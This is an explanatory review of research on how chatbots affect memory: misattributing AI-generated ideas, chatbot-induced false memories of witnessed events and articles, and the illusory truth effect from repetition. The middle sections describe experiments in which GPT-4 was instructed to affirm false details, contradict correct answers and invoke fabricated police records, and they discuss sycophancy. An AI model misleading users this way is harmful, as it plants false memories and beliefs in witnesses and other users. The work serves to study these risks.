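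Zindulka and colleagues argue that participants relied mainly on memory rather than on clues in the text. They point out that participants identified the source of sentences about 80% to 90% of the time, whereas people who try to detect AI-generated text are usually right only 50% to 55% of the time. But those people generally judge text by strangers, while the participants had to tell a chatbot's writing from their own, which should be easier. In addition, 139 of the 184 participants used AI tools at least several times a week, and the researchers note that poor detection is particularly common among people who do not use AI regularly. When asked about their strategies, 58.2% of the participants mentioned writing style.

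The researchers also point out that AI use made participants less likely to recognise a solution at all, which suggests a weaker memory from the start. This is good evidence about item memory, but it does not show how participants chose a source for the solutions they did recognise.

A better test would show people only the keywords for each idea, or rewrite all the sentences in the same style. If participants still claimed most of the AI ideas that they had explained themselves, wording could not be the reason, but the improvement effect could. Writing a sentence about an idea resembles the work that led Perfect and Stark's students to claim other people's ideas. The improvement effect probably also contributed to the result here, but it is a weaker explanation for why participants attributed their own ideas to AI.

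### Claiming ideas and giving them away

People sometimes mistook the chatbot's contributions for their own and sometimes credited the chatbot with theirs. To separate memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a multinomial processing tree model, the kind Metzger and colleagues used for the trivia websites, separately to the answers about ideas and the answers about sentences.

| Estimate | Ideas | Sentences |
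|---|---|---|
| Recognising a solution as old | .86 | .86 |
| Remembering the source of a recognised solution | .39 | .62 |
| Guessing "with AI" when the source is forgotten | .43 | .60 |

Participants who had forgotten the source were slightly more likely to attribute ideas to themselves and sentences to AI. For AI ideas that participants recognised, the estimated chance of forgetting the source was .61 and the chance of then guessing "on my own" was .57, so they would claim about 35% of these ideas as their own. They would credit AI with about 26% of their own ideas. They would also claim about 15% of the sentences written with AI and credit AI with about 23% of those they had written alone.

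Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea resembles a person's own thoughts because it has no particular wording, while a fluent sentence seems more like a chatbot's work. Participants' tendency to attribute sentences to AI may also have come partly from the unfamiliar sentences in the test. The researchers supplied these, so they did not sound like the participant, and the statistical model uses the same guessing estimate for them as for the other sentences.

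The model's estimates do not settle the dispute about wording. The model counts correct answers beyond those expected from guessing as memories, even if participants worked them out from the style of a sentence. This could partly explain why the estimate was higher for sentences than for ideas, since participants could see only the sentences. The model also averages over the four combinations. With a guessing estimate of .43, it cannot produce an accuracy as low as 37.7% for AI ideas, even if participants remembered nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the model missed some of the dependence between answers and describe the estimates as summaries of average behaviour.

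Some of the wrong answers may have been guesses rather than false beliefs, because participants had to choose between "On my own" and "With AI support" even if they had no idea which was right. A person can also know that AI was involved and decide not to mention it. Zindulka and colleagues contrast their results with this "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people feel little ownership of an AI-generated text but do not publicly name AI as its author.

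Unlike Brown and Murphy, the researchers also did not ask participants to come up with new ideas, so the experiment does not show how often people later present a chatbot's suggestion as a new idea of their own. In Perfect, Field and Jones's experiment with human partners, one partner introduced themselves as an expert on one of the topics. This influenced which old ideas people offered as new, but not which ones they recalled as their own. How much expertise users attribute to a chatbot could therefore affect whether they later offer its ideas as new.

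### Copying and pasting

The rules for using the chatbot were unusual. When participants had it, they could not type in the answer box, only paste text from the chat and delete parts of it. Without it, they had to type their whole answer.

This ensured that the final text came from the chatbot, but it also removed much of the mixing that happens in ordinary writing. People often take half a sentence from a chatbot, change the verb and add an example. If the volunteer did that with his fundraising plan, its style would be a poorer clue to who had written it. He would also have put more work into the chatbot's text, which should make him more likely to claim it as his own. The experiment may therefore underestimate how often people confuse their own sentences with a chatbot's.

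The rules also meant that researchers could record a participant's own idea as made with AI. A participant who already had a good idea while using the chatbot had to get the chatbot to write it and then paste it back, rather than typing it in. If they later answered "on my own", the answer would count as an error even though they had correctly remembered who thought of the idea. This can't have happened with every idea, but the experiment does not show how common it was.

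The participants had an easier task than most users in one respect. They used the chatbot for either all five ideas on a problem or none, so a participant who remembered chatting with it about ocean plastic could work out the source of all five. In everyday work, people often mix their own ideas and a chatbot's in the same list.

### Confidence in the wrong source

Participants were generally sure of their answers. On a scale from 0 ("Very unsure") to 100 ("Very sure"), their average confidence about the source of an idea was 85.2 when they had not used AI, 80.0 for AI ideas with their own sentences, 80.3 for their own ideas with AI sentences, and 78.9 when they had used AI for both. Confidence was only about five points lower for AI ideas with their own sentences than without AI, while accuracy fell from 92.4% to 37.7%.

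Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right. When they had worked entirely alone, they were about 11 points more confident in correct answers about ideas than in wrong ones. When they had used AI for both steps, the difference was 5 points. In the two mixed conditions it was less than 2 points and not statistically significant. This is consistent with people relying on the wording, because a sentence in their own style would seem equally convincing whether or not the idea was theirs.

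Participants judged the sources of sentences more realistically. Their confidence averaged 86.3 without AI and between 83.0 and 83.4 in the other three conditions. In all four conditions, they were more confident when they were right.

At the end, the participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. On average, they overestimated their scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative, so a person who correctly identified the sources of 60% of the ideas would typically guess about 67%. The overconfidence was modest, but people who thought they had done well on ideas had not reliably done better than the others.

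In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka argues that universities cannot realistically expect students to disclose from memory how they used AI in coursework. The experiment supports this claim when students have to separate ideas from wording a week later. It gives less reason to doubt students who say they used no AI, since participants rarely misjudged work they had done entirely alone. Students might do better if they filled in a disclosure form on the day they finished an essay, but the researchers tested only one delay.

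## False memories of events after talking to a chatbot

After a collision, a driver might ask a chatbot to turn her notes into a statement for her insurer. The chatbot might add that the other car braked sharply, which isn't in her notes. If she later remembers seeing the car brake, she has mistaken a sentence she read for something she witnessed.

If talking to a chatbot gave someone false memories of an earlier event, this would be an example of the misinformation effect, in which misleading information people receive after an event causes errors in their memory of it. Researchers have studied the effect for half a century, mostly with questions, written accounts and conversations between witnesses. Only a few experiments have used chatbots, and in the best-known ones the researchers instructed the chatbot to mislead people.

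### Broken glass that was never there

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents. They asked some viewers how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports that viewers asked the "smashed into" question gave higher estimates. A week later, those viewers were also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although there was none.

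Loftus and Palmer proposed that people had merged what they saw with what the question implied, and so remembered a more violent accident. Hundreds of later experiments used a more direct procedure, in which people watch an event, receive a false detail about it and then take a memory test. Researchers have led people to remember a yield sign where there was a stop sign, for example, or a brown jacket where there was a green one.

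### Three explanations

Loftus and Hoffman (1989) discuss a witness called Mike, who saw a hammer but later recalled a screwdriver because of misleading information. At least three things could lead him to do this:

- The misleading information has altered or weakened his memory of the hammer.
- He remembers the screwdriver but is confused about its source, so he thinks he saw it when he only read about it.
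- He doesn't remember seeing any tool, and says "screwdriver" because he assumes that what he read was accurate.

Different explanations can be true of different people in the same experiment, and more than one can be true of the same person. The first explanation troubled many psychologists because textbooks taught that stored memories are permanent and that forgetting is only a failure to retrieve them. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the usual memory test could produce a misinformation effect even if nobody's memory of the event had changed.

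In the usual test, people who saw a hammer and later read that it was a screwdriver choose between the two. McCloskey and Zaragoza replaced the screwdriver with a wrench, which nobody had seen or read about. If the misleading information had erased people's memory of the hammer, they would have to guess between hammer and wrench, and would do worse than people who had read nothing misleading.

An invented example shows how the two tests differ. Suppose 40% of people remember the hammer after watching the event. The other 60% guess, except that half of those who read about a screwdriver choose it when it is an option. The table shows how many people would correctly choose the hammer.

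| What happened | Hammer or screwdriver | Hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Read nothing misleading | 70% | 70% |
| Read "screwdriver", no memories of the hammer lost | 55% | 70% |
| Read "screwdriver", half the memories of the hammer lost | 40% | 60% |

In the second row, the usual test shows a misinformation effect of 15 points even though nobody's memory of the hammer has changed. McCloskey and Zaragoza's results fit this pattern. Their participants did about as well on the modified test after misleading information as without it.

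Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the modified test might not be sensitive enough. If the misleading information had erased only one in ten memories of the hammer in the invented example, the scores would be 70% and 68%, and a small experiment would probably miss the difference. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, changed the test again by asking people to answer "yes" or "no" to each item, so that someone who remembered both tools could accept both.

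### Asking where a detail came from

The modified test does not offer the screwdriver as an answer, so it cannot distinguish source confusion from reporting a detail without remembering it. In 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson, two of the psychologists who developed the source monitoring framework, approached this problem by asking people about sources. Participants looked at a picture of an office and then read a description that mentioned objects not in the picture. On an ordinary yes-or-no test, the description led people to say they had seen these objects. The effect disappeared among participants who were instead asked whether each object had been in the picture, the text, both or neither.

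The question about sources seems to have replaced a quick judgement with a more careful one.

A source question doesn't always prevent the error, and someone who trusts the text might still answer "both". In a 1990 experiment, Lindsay therefore told participants, truthfully, that the account they had heard contained no correct answers to the test questions, so anyone who remembered hearing a detail there had a reason to leave it out. When the account and the event had been hard to tell apart, participants still reported having seen some of the false details. This is better evidence of source confusion than a simple "yes" when asked whether they saw something.

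Researchers still discuss several explanations for these false memories. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, lists replacement of the original memory, coexistence of the original and false memories, and misattribution of the source. An experiment with a chatbot can distinguish between these explanations only if researchers ask participants where they got each detail, or tell them before the test that the chatbot was wrong.

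### An AI police interviewer

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, carried out an early experiment of this kind with a chatbot. Loftus was one of the authors. They showed 200 adults a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop, which lasted two and a half minutes. After a short game of Pac-Man, the participants joined one of four groups of 50:

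- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on an online form.
- The scripted chatbot group answered the same questions in a chat window, one at a time.
- The generative chatbot group also answered them in a chat window, but OpenAI's GPT-4 commented on their answers.

The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, but the robbers had arrived on foot. Someone trying to remember a camera may not question whether there was a car. Loftus says in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory.

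After another short break, all four groups answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a scale from 1 ("Definitely No") to 7 ("Definitely Yes"). The car was one of five false details, along with a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. The researchers counted any answer above 4 about one of these details as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the participants answered the same questions again.

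The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants said they had seen.

| Group | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is a share of details, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users. On average, people who had talked to the generative chatbot reported 1.82 of the five details. In the first session, this was significantly more than in any other group. The scripted chatbot and survey groups did not differ significantly.

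After a week, the generative chatbot group differed significantly only from the control group. Its lead over the survey group had shrunk from about 15 points to less than 8, because the survey group now reported more false details. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the generative chatbot's influence lasted a week, but weaker evidence that it was still greater than the misleading survey's.

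Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable because the conversations were more engaging. The first memory test may also help explain why the other groups caught up. The control group's false-memory rate nearly doubled in a week, although nobody had asked them the misleading questions. They had read about the car and the tattoo only in the test, and may later have mistaken these details for parts of the video. Since every group took the first test, it could have raised all the one-week rates.

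### How the chatbot treated wrong answers

The researchers had instructed the generative chatbot to treat the false detail as correct, so when participants accepted the detail, it told them that their answer fit the evidence. It often elaborated on the detail too. After one participant agreed about the security camera, the chatbot replied that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces.

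The chatbot also disputed correct answers. One participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo, and none did. The chatbot replied that the answer did not match the police records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later said they had seen it.

Chan and colleagues connect their results with sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sycophancy may describe the conversation about the camera, but not the one about the tattoo, in which the chatbot contradicted the participant.

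A person who believes that the police have records of a tattoo has good reason to report one, even if they don't remember it. The follow-up question was about what participants had seen, but some may have answered with what they now believed. The researchers did not ask participants where they had learned each detail or tell them before the test that the chatbot had been wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people reported the false details, but not how many falsely remembered seeing them.

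Chan and colleagues report that average confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the generative chatbot group as in the control group (1.02 against 0.475, on a scale from 0 to 3). But their scoring rule gave every false memory at least 1 point, so an average of 0.475 must include zeros from cases with no false memory. The chatbot group's higher average may therefore partly reflect more false memories rather than greater confidence in each one.

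### A misleading discussion of an article

People more often ask chatbots about things they have read than about robberies they have witnessed. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could change what 180 people remembered of an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain.

After a short unrelated task, one group did nothing further with the article. Two others read a summary of it by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was honest for one group and mixed false details with true ones for the other. The last two discussed the article with the same model, which was again honest with one group and misleading with the other. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that each group had 36 people. Everyone then answered "Yes", "No" or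 "Unsure" to 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, and rated their confidence. Ten of the points were true and five were misinformation.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false details and the fewest true ones. They were also less confident in their accurate memories than people in the honest groups. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report in their abstract that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but according to Hedrih the increase was too small to rule out chance.

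The test was closer to a source question than the test in the robbery experiment, because participants had to say whether a point had been in the article. Someone who remembered that only the chatbot had mentioned the point could correctly answer "No". The option to answer "Unsure" should also have reduced guessing.

But even readers who remembered the conversation perfectly might have answered "Yes". If a chatbot mentions a fact while discussing an article, a reader may reasonably assume that the fact came from the article. That reader would be trusting the chatbot, not confusing it with the article. The researchers could have measured how often this happened by offering the answer "The chatbot said so, but I don't remember it from the article".

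The experiment tested memory only a short time after the conversation, so it does not show whether the false details lasted. The drop in accurate memories also matters, because a chatbot that makes people doubt what they read could harm their memory of it without adding anything false.

### Does the conversation itself matter?

In both experiments, people had more false memories after talking with a misleading generative chatbot than after encountering misinformation in another form. But the conversations differed from the other conditions in several ways, so it is unclear whether the dialogue itself caused the increase.

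In the robbery experiment, asking misleading questions on a form raised the rate of false memories from 10.8% to 21.6%. Moving the questions into a chat window raised it by another 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Adding GPT-4's comments raised it by nearly 10 points more, which was statistically significant, so the comments seem to have mattered more than the chat window.

The chatbot's comments repeated the false detail, told people whether they were right, added new details and referred to evidence that the police supposedly had. Any of these could also mislead people on paper. Chan and colleagues did not include a group that filled in a form with the same comments printed after each answer. If such a form misled people just as often, a conversation would not be necessary to produce the false memories.

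Experiments without AI give good reason to suspect that repeating a false suggestion strengthens its effect on memory. Loftus and colleagues describe a study by Mitchell and Zaragoza in which people watched a film of a burglary and a police chase, then encountered false suggestions either once or three times. Three exposures had a greater effect than one, and the effect was greater still when the repeated suggestions varied in form.

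The number of people who provide a false detail seems to matter less than how often it is repeated. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility independently of repetition* reports that people who received a false detail from several eyewitnesses were no more likely to accept it than people who received it equally often from one. They may rely on how easily the detail comes to mind without considering how many sources it had. If this applies to chatbots, one chatbot that mentions a detail three times could have about as much influence as three witnesses who each mention it once.

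Feedback is another likely cause. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which interviewers pressed witnesses to make up details and then confirmed some of their answers, which led to more false memories. Loftus told The Atlantic, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." A form can give feedback too, but a chatbot can tailor it to what the person types.

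False details can mislead people less in conversation with another person than in text. In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, they had less effect when they came from someone secretly working with the researchers than when people read them in a written statement. People may doubt another witness's memory more than a written account.

Other findings suggest that false details can be harder to resist when they come from a discussion. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* reviews studies in which witnesses first wrote down their memories on a structured form. In one pair of experiments, this protected them against false details in a news report and in misleading questions. It did not protect witnesses in two other studies, where the false details came from a discussion between witnesses or a recording of one. But those studies also changed the form or limited the time for completing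 it, which may be why it did not help.

A chatbot's messages are written, like a statement, but they respond to the user. Researchers could isolate the effect of taking part by having some people talk to a misleading chatbot and others read the transcripts. Both groups would see the same false details the same number of times. If the people who talked to the chatbot reported more of those details, typing replies and thinking about its questions must have contributed to the difference.

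### Disliking the source

Distrusting a chatbot may not help a user resist its mistakes. *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory* (Shao, 2026) provides some evidence for this, although its sources were human interviewers. In three preregistered studies, participants learned a short narrative to prepare for an interview and then answered questions about it. Some questions contained no misinformation, some stated it outright and others only implied it. A statement that a karate champion hit a brick, for example, implies that the brick broke.

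The participants also rated the interviewers' competence, sociability and morality. They gave lower ratings to interviewers who had stated false information outright, which suggests that many of them noticed something wrong. But these ratings were not associated with the accuracy of their memories. Stated and implied misinformation both led to more memory errors, though implied misinformation lowered the interviewers' ratings less. Shao, Hundley and Willis (2023), in *Perception of Sources with Misinformation*, had already found that people gave similar ratings to neutral sources and sources who only implied falsehoods.

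*Would you believe an intoxicated witness?* describes a similar result with pairs of witnesses. People accepted more misinformation from a partner they believed was a police officer than from one they believed was an electrician, and they rated the officer as more credible. But a person's credibility rating did not predict how far they went along with their partner's account. A source's apparent expertise may influence people in ways they cannot report.

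The robbery experiment provides a little evidence about whether trust in AI and experience with it are related to false memories. Participants who rated the AI as more trustworthy did not report significantly more false details. People with less experience of chatbots did report more, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. These two findings are hard to reconcile, and they came from a model with 17 predictors, so one or both could be due to chance. Age, gender and education had no significant effect, although Chan and colleagues had predicted that they would.

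Distrust may still be useful despite the lack of association, because Shao's participants rated the interviewers themselves rather than judging whether a particular statement was false. The driver might dislike her chatbot and still not check what it said about the brakes.

### Chatbots that are not trying to mislead

The rate of 36.4% is not an estimate of how often chatbots give people false memories in ordinary use, which depends on how often a chatbot introduces a false detail about something the user has witnessed or read, and how often the user then adopts it. In the experiments by Chan and Pataranutaporn, the researchers made sure that false details were introduced, so the results can only help to estimate how often people adopt them. Even the control group in the robbery experiment reported 10.8% of the false details without any prompting.

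Ordinary chatbot use differs from the experiments in other ways that could make false memories more or less common. Few chatbots claim to have police records, which could lower the rate. But the participants heard the false details within minutes of the robbery video, and Loftus and colleagues report that people accept misinformation more readily after a long delay, when their memory of the event has weakened. A driver who writes her statement two weeks after a collision might therefore be easier to mislead, though she also has more to lose from an error and might check more carefully.

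Neither chatbot experiment included a human interviewer who made the same misleading comments, so neither can show that AI has an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. That claim comes from MIT Media Lab, where the researchers did this work. Chan and colleagues themselves cite a study in which a social robot that gave people wrong information influenced their memories about as much as humans did.

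Chatbots can also introduce unintended errors, and AI-written police reports carry the same risk, as Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) note in their study of safeguards. No direct replication of either chatbot experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest recent study, *Tell Me What I Missed* by Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), used a chatbot that was not instructed to mislead.

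Zhou and colleagues asked 28 people to watch a 36-second video of an apparent robbery once. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen used the ordinary version. The other 15 used a version with instructions, based on guidance for interviewing eyewitnesses, to ask open questions and avoid leading ones. For example, if someone mentioned a vehicle, the chatbot could ask what colour the vehicle was but not whether it was red.

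An hour after finishing, the participants answered 50 factual questions about the video with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Both groups scored 24.2 on average. The groups were small enough that this result is compatible with a true difference of about three points in either direction, so the instructions may have had an effect.

The instructions may have helped people judge their own memories. In the guided group, people who felt they understood the event clearly tended to score higher. In the group with ordinary GPT-4, people who felt this way tended to rate GPT's accuracy higher instead. These are correlations in groups of 13 and 15 people, so they are tentative until a larger study tests them.

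Some participants submitted GPT-4's text unchanged, some edited it, and others wrote the statement themselves and asked only for help with structure or language. The driver would risk more by accepting a complete draft than by asking for grammar corrections, since the chatbot could add more details when writing a full draft. Zhou and colleagues had no group that wrote without GPT-4, so their study cannot show whether using it made people's memories better or worse.

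## Repetition and the feeling that a claim is true

People are more likely to misremember an event if they hear a misleading suggestion about it several times. Repetition also affects what people believe about general facts, such as whether a painkiller interferes with blood pressure tablets. The illusory truth effect is the tendency of people to rate a statement as truer because they have seen or heard it before, even without new evidence. Nearly all the research on this effect has used trivia, headlines or advertising claims rather than statements from chatbots.

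Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in 1977. Hassan and Barber (2021) describe the study in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. People rated how true plausible statements seemed in three sessions, and some of the statements appeared in every session. The ratings of these repeated statements rose from session to session, whether the statements were true or false.

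### A standard experiment

Most later experiments have an exposure phase and a test phase. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, showed British adults 64 trivia statements and asked them to sort them by topic, such as geography or sports. Half of the statements were false, such as the claim that a galactic year takes 2,500 terrestrial years. The researchers had tested statements on other people and chosen the ones they were least sure about.

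Immediately afterwards, the participants saw 16 of the old statements mixed with 16 new ones. They rated each from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"). Old statements averaged 4.80 and new ones 4.12. Statements that were old for some participants were new for others, so their content cannot explain the difference.

### The size of the effect

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, perhaps because small studies with weak results often go unpublished. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated an average illusory truth effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

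The statistic g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a g of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen rating of an old statement will be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In one of Hassan and Barber's experiments, participants' average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of 0.67 on a six-point scale, so a g of 0.37 would be about a quarter of a point.

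The effect varied widely between studies. The table shows Ye and colleagues' estimates for different conditions, not adjusted for other differences between the studies.

| Condition | g | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| **First exposure** | | |
| Only read or heard the statement | 0.47 | 73 |
| Did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| Judged whether it was true | 0.10 | 78 |
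| **Cue about its truth** | | |
| Cue that it was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 287 |
| Cue that it was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| **Wording of the repeat** | | |
| Same words | 0.36 | 350 |
| Different words, same meaning | 0.63 | 16 |
| **Delay before the test** | | |
| None | 0.46 | 135 |
| Later the same day | 0.33 | 138 |
| Up to a week | 0.36 | 47 |
| More than a week | 0.25 | 41 |

Repetition made statements seem true to a substantially smaller degree when people judged each statement's truth the first time they encountered it, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Making that judgment may bring relevant knowledge to mind, so people rely less on familiarity later. But the protection seems to disappear after about two days.

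Cues that a statement was false reversed the effect on average: people rated statements they had seen before as less true than new ones. Information that the source was unreliable had a strong influence (g = −0.73, from 16 results). Simple "false" labels had no reliable influence, but that estimate comes from only five results. General warnings that some statements might be false also made no clear difference.

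The higher estimate for reworded statements also comes from few results and did not differ reliably from the estimate for identical wording, but it suggests that the effect persists when statements are reworded. Delay had no consistent influence across studies, and whether the statements were true made no reliable difference.

### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

The most widely accepted explanation is that people process a statement more easily the second time and take this ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign of truth. Fluency is often a reasonable guide, because a true claim tends to come up more often than any particular false one. Hassan and Barber point out that people also give higher truth ratings to statements in an easy-to-read font, even without repetition. According to *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth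 effect*, the increase in fluency is automatic, but people can learn to interpret it differently.

Another explanation, referential theory, holds that people judge a statement by how well its parts fit together in memory. Some ideas, such as "student" and "teacher", are already strongly linked. When people read that the zipper was invented in Norway, they link two ideas that had little connection before. The next time they read it, the statement fits what is in their memory, so it seems more plausible. This explanation is compatible with fluency, since coherent links could make a statement easier to process.

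The third explanation, source dissociation, depends most directly on source memory. People remember a claim but forget that they saw it earlier in the experiment, so they attribute it to a more credible source. If the woman with the blood pressure tablets misremembered a chatbot's warning as her doctor's, the warning would seem to have independent support when she saw it again.

### Familiarity against memory for the source

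Repetition makes a claim more familiar, but remembering its source can give people a reason to reject it. In *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*, Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) used this conflict to separate the two influences. They paired statements with sources that participants had reason to consider truthful or untruthful, then asked participants to rate those statements and new ones.

Someone who remembers that a statement came from an untruthful source should rate it as false. If they have forgotten the source, the statement may still seem familiar and therefore true. Suppose, for example, that people call 50% of new statements true, but 70% of old statements whose source they have forgotten. When they remember the source, they always follow it. The share of statements from an untruthful source that they call true is then 70% of the share whose source they have forgotten.

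| Sources remembered | Truthful source: called true | Untruthful source: called true | New: called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 63% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% | 49% | 50% |
| 60% | 88% | 28% | 50% |

With these numbers, statements from the untruthful source seem truer than new ones unless people remember at least 29% of the sources. Begg and colleagues found that participants did rate statements from untruthful sources as truer than new ones, unless the sources were especially memorable. When participants had less control over their answers, recollection influenced the answers less, but familiarity influenced them as much as before.

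Other experiments fit this account. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 study by Law in which participants read marketing claims from a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, or an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. They rated the claims 15 minutes later, without seeing the sources. Participants gave higher ratings to claims from the trustworthy source only when they remembered the source. When they had forgotten it, they rated claims from the untrustworthy source as truer than new claims. Henkel and Mattson found in *Reading is believing* (2011) that repetition made statements seem more valid whether the source was reliable or unreliable, even when people remembered little about the statements or the source.

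However, repetition can make a claim seem truer even when people haven't forgotten its source. Nadarevic and colleagues displayed sources while participants made their judgements. In one of their experiments, 80 students in Germany first read headlines without a source, then rated how true headlines were when they appeared under the names of real or invented news outlets. The students trusted the real outlets more and rated their headlines as truer. But they also rated headlines they had seen before as truer, by about the same amount for both kinds of outlet. They even rated familiar headlines from invented outlets as truer than new headlines from real ones.

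A person can therefore see exactly who is making a claim and still find it more convincing because it is familiar.

### Does the effect grow as people forget the source?

If source dissociation explains why repeated statements seem truer, the effect should grow over time, because people should become more likely to credit a statement to a better source as they forget where they came across it. If the effect instead depends on fluency or familiarity, it should shrink as these fade.

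Henderson and colleagues invited their participants back after a day, a week and a month to test how the effect changes over time. Each time, participants rated 16 statements from the first session that they had not seen since, along with 16 new ones. The analysis included 567 people, of whom 507 completed the last session.

| Delay | Old statements | New statements | Difference | Participants who rated old statements higher |
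|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

The effect shrank with each longer delay, the opposite of what source dissociation predicts, although it was still statistically significant after a month. This is stronger evidence about delay than the comparison in Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, because the same people took every test with the same kind of material. In the meta-analysis, studies with different delays often differed in other ways too.

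The result also counts against the idea that people discount fluency when they know where it comes from. Repetition influenced participants most in the first session, when they should have been most aware of it.

But the experiment does not rule out that people sometimes credit a familiar claim to the wrong source. Henderson and colleagues did not design it to separate the explanations, and they did not require participants to say where they thought they had encountered each statement. Some participants could have misattributed more statements over the month while familiarity faded even faster. The trivia also had no untrustworthy source for people to forget, so the experiment provides little evidence about claims that people at first had reason to reject. Those claims are the subject of research on the sleeper effect, in which a discounted message gains influence over time.

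Speckmann and Unkelbach provide more direct evidence of misattribution in *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024). In four experiments, they asked 773 people whether they had known trivia statements before the study. According to PsyPost's *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?*, participants were more likely to say yes if they had already seen the statement during the study. In one experiment, participants also had to say where they had come across the statement, but they rarely withdrew their claim to have known it. Misattribution therefore seems to occur, even if it is not the main cause of the illusory truth effect.

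### What to expect when a chatbot repeats a claim

A chatbot may tell the woman that her painkiller and tablets should not be taken together, explain why, and repeat the warning in a summary. When she asks about headaches two weeks later, it may give the same warning in different words. The research with trivia suggests that each repetition could make the warning seem truer, whether or not it is correct, and rewording it should not prevent this.

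The first repetition should matter most. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, 57 people saw statements up to 27 times in one session and, a week later, rated how true they seemed on a six-point scale. New statements averaged 3.64, those seen once 4.26, those seen nine times 4.78 and those seen 27 times 4.87. If a chatbot makes the same point five times in one answer, the last few repetitions would therefore make it seem only slightly more true. Repeating the point in separate sessions might have more effect, because spaced repetitions have stronger effects, according to *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*.

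Too much repetition could also make users suspicious. Hassan and Barber discuss a study by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about microcredits up to seven times. The repetition made the claim more believable, but it also reduced belief by making readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports the opposite effect on trust, so it is unclear whether a repetitive chatbot would lose or gain trust. A user who does not notice the repetition has no reason to become suspicious, and Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues found in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* (2024) that people generally underestimate how much repetition influences them.

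A correction may seem less true to people who have already seen the claim it contradicts. In the experiment with 80 students, Nadarevic and colleagues changed one word in some headlines so that they contradicted an earlier version, for example by naming Italy instead of Turkey as the main producer of hazelnuts. Students gave these headlines an average truth rating of 3.14, compared with 3.37 for new headlines and 3.91 for exact repeats. If the chatbot first told the woman that the painkiller was safe and corrected itself later, the correction might seem less true than if it had come first. However, a chatbot can admit its mistake and explain the correction, whereas the changed headlines came with no admission or explanation.

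Users who question an answer when they first read it should be less susceptible to the effect of repetition, at least for a day or two. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicines usually wants to know whether something is true, unlike a participant sorting trivia into topics. Such users may resemble the people who judged truth at first exposure, for whom Ye and colleagues found little effect. Users may be more vulnerable to claims the chatbot mentions in passing, because they have less reason to evaluate them.

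### Experiments with AI-written text

No experiment seems to have tested how a user's belief in a claim changes when a chatbot repeats it over several turns or sessions. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) and *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) examine the separate question of whether repetition changes the ratings that language models give.

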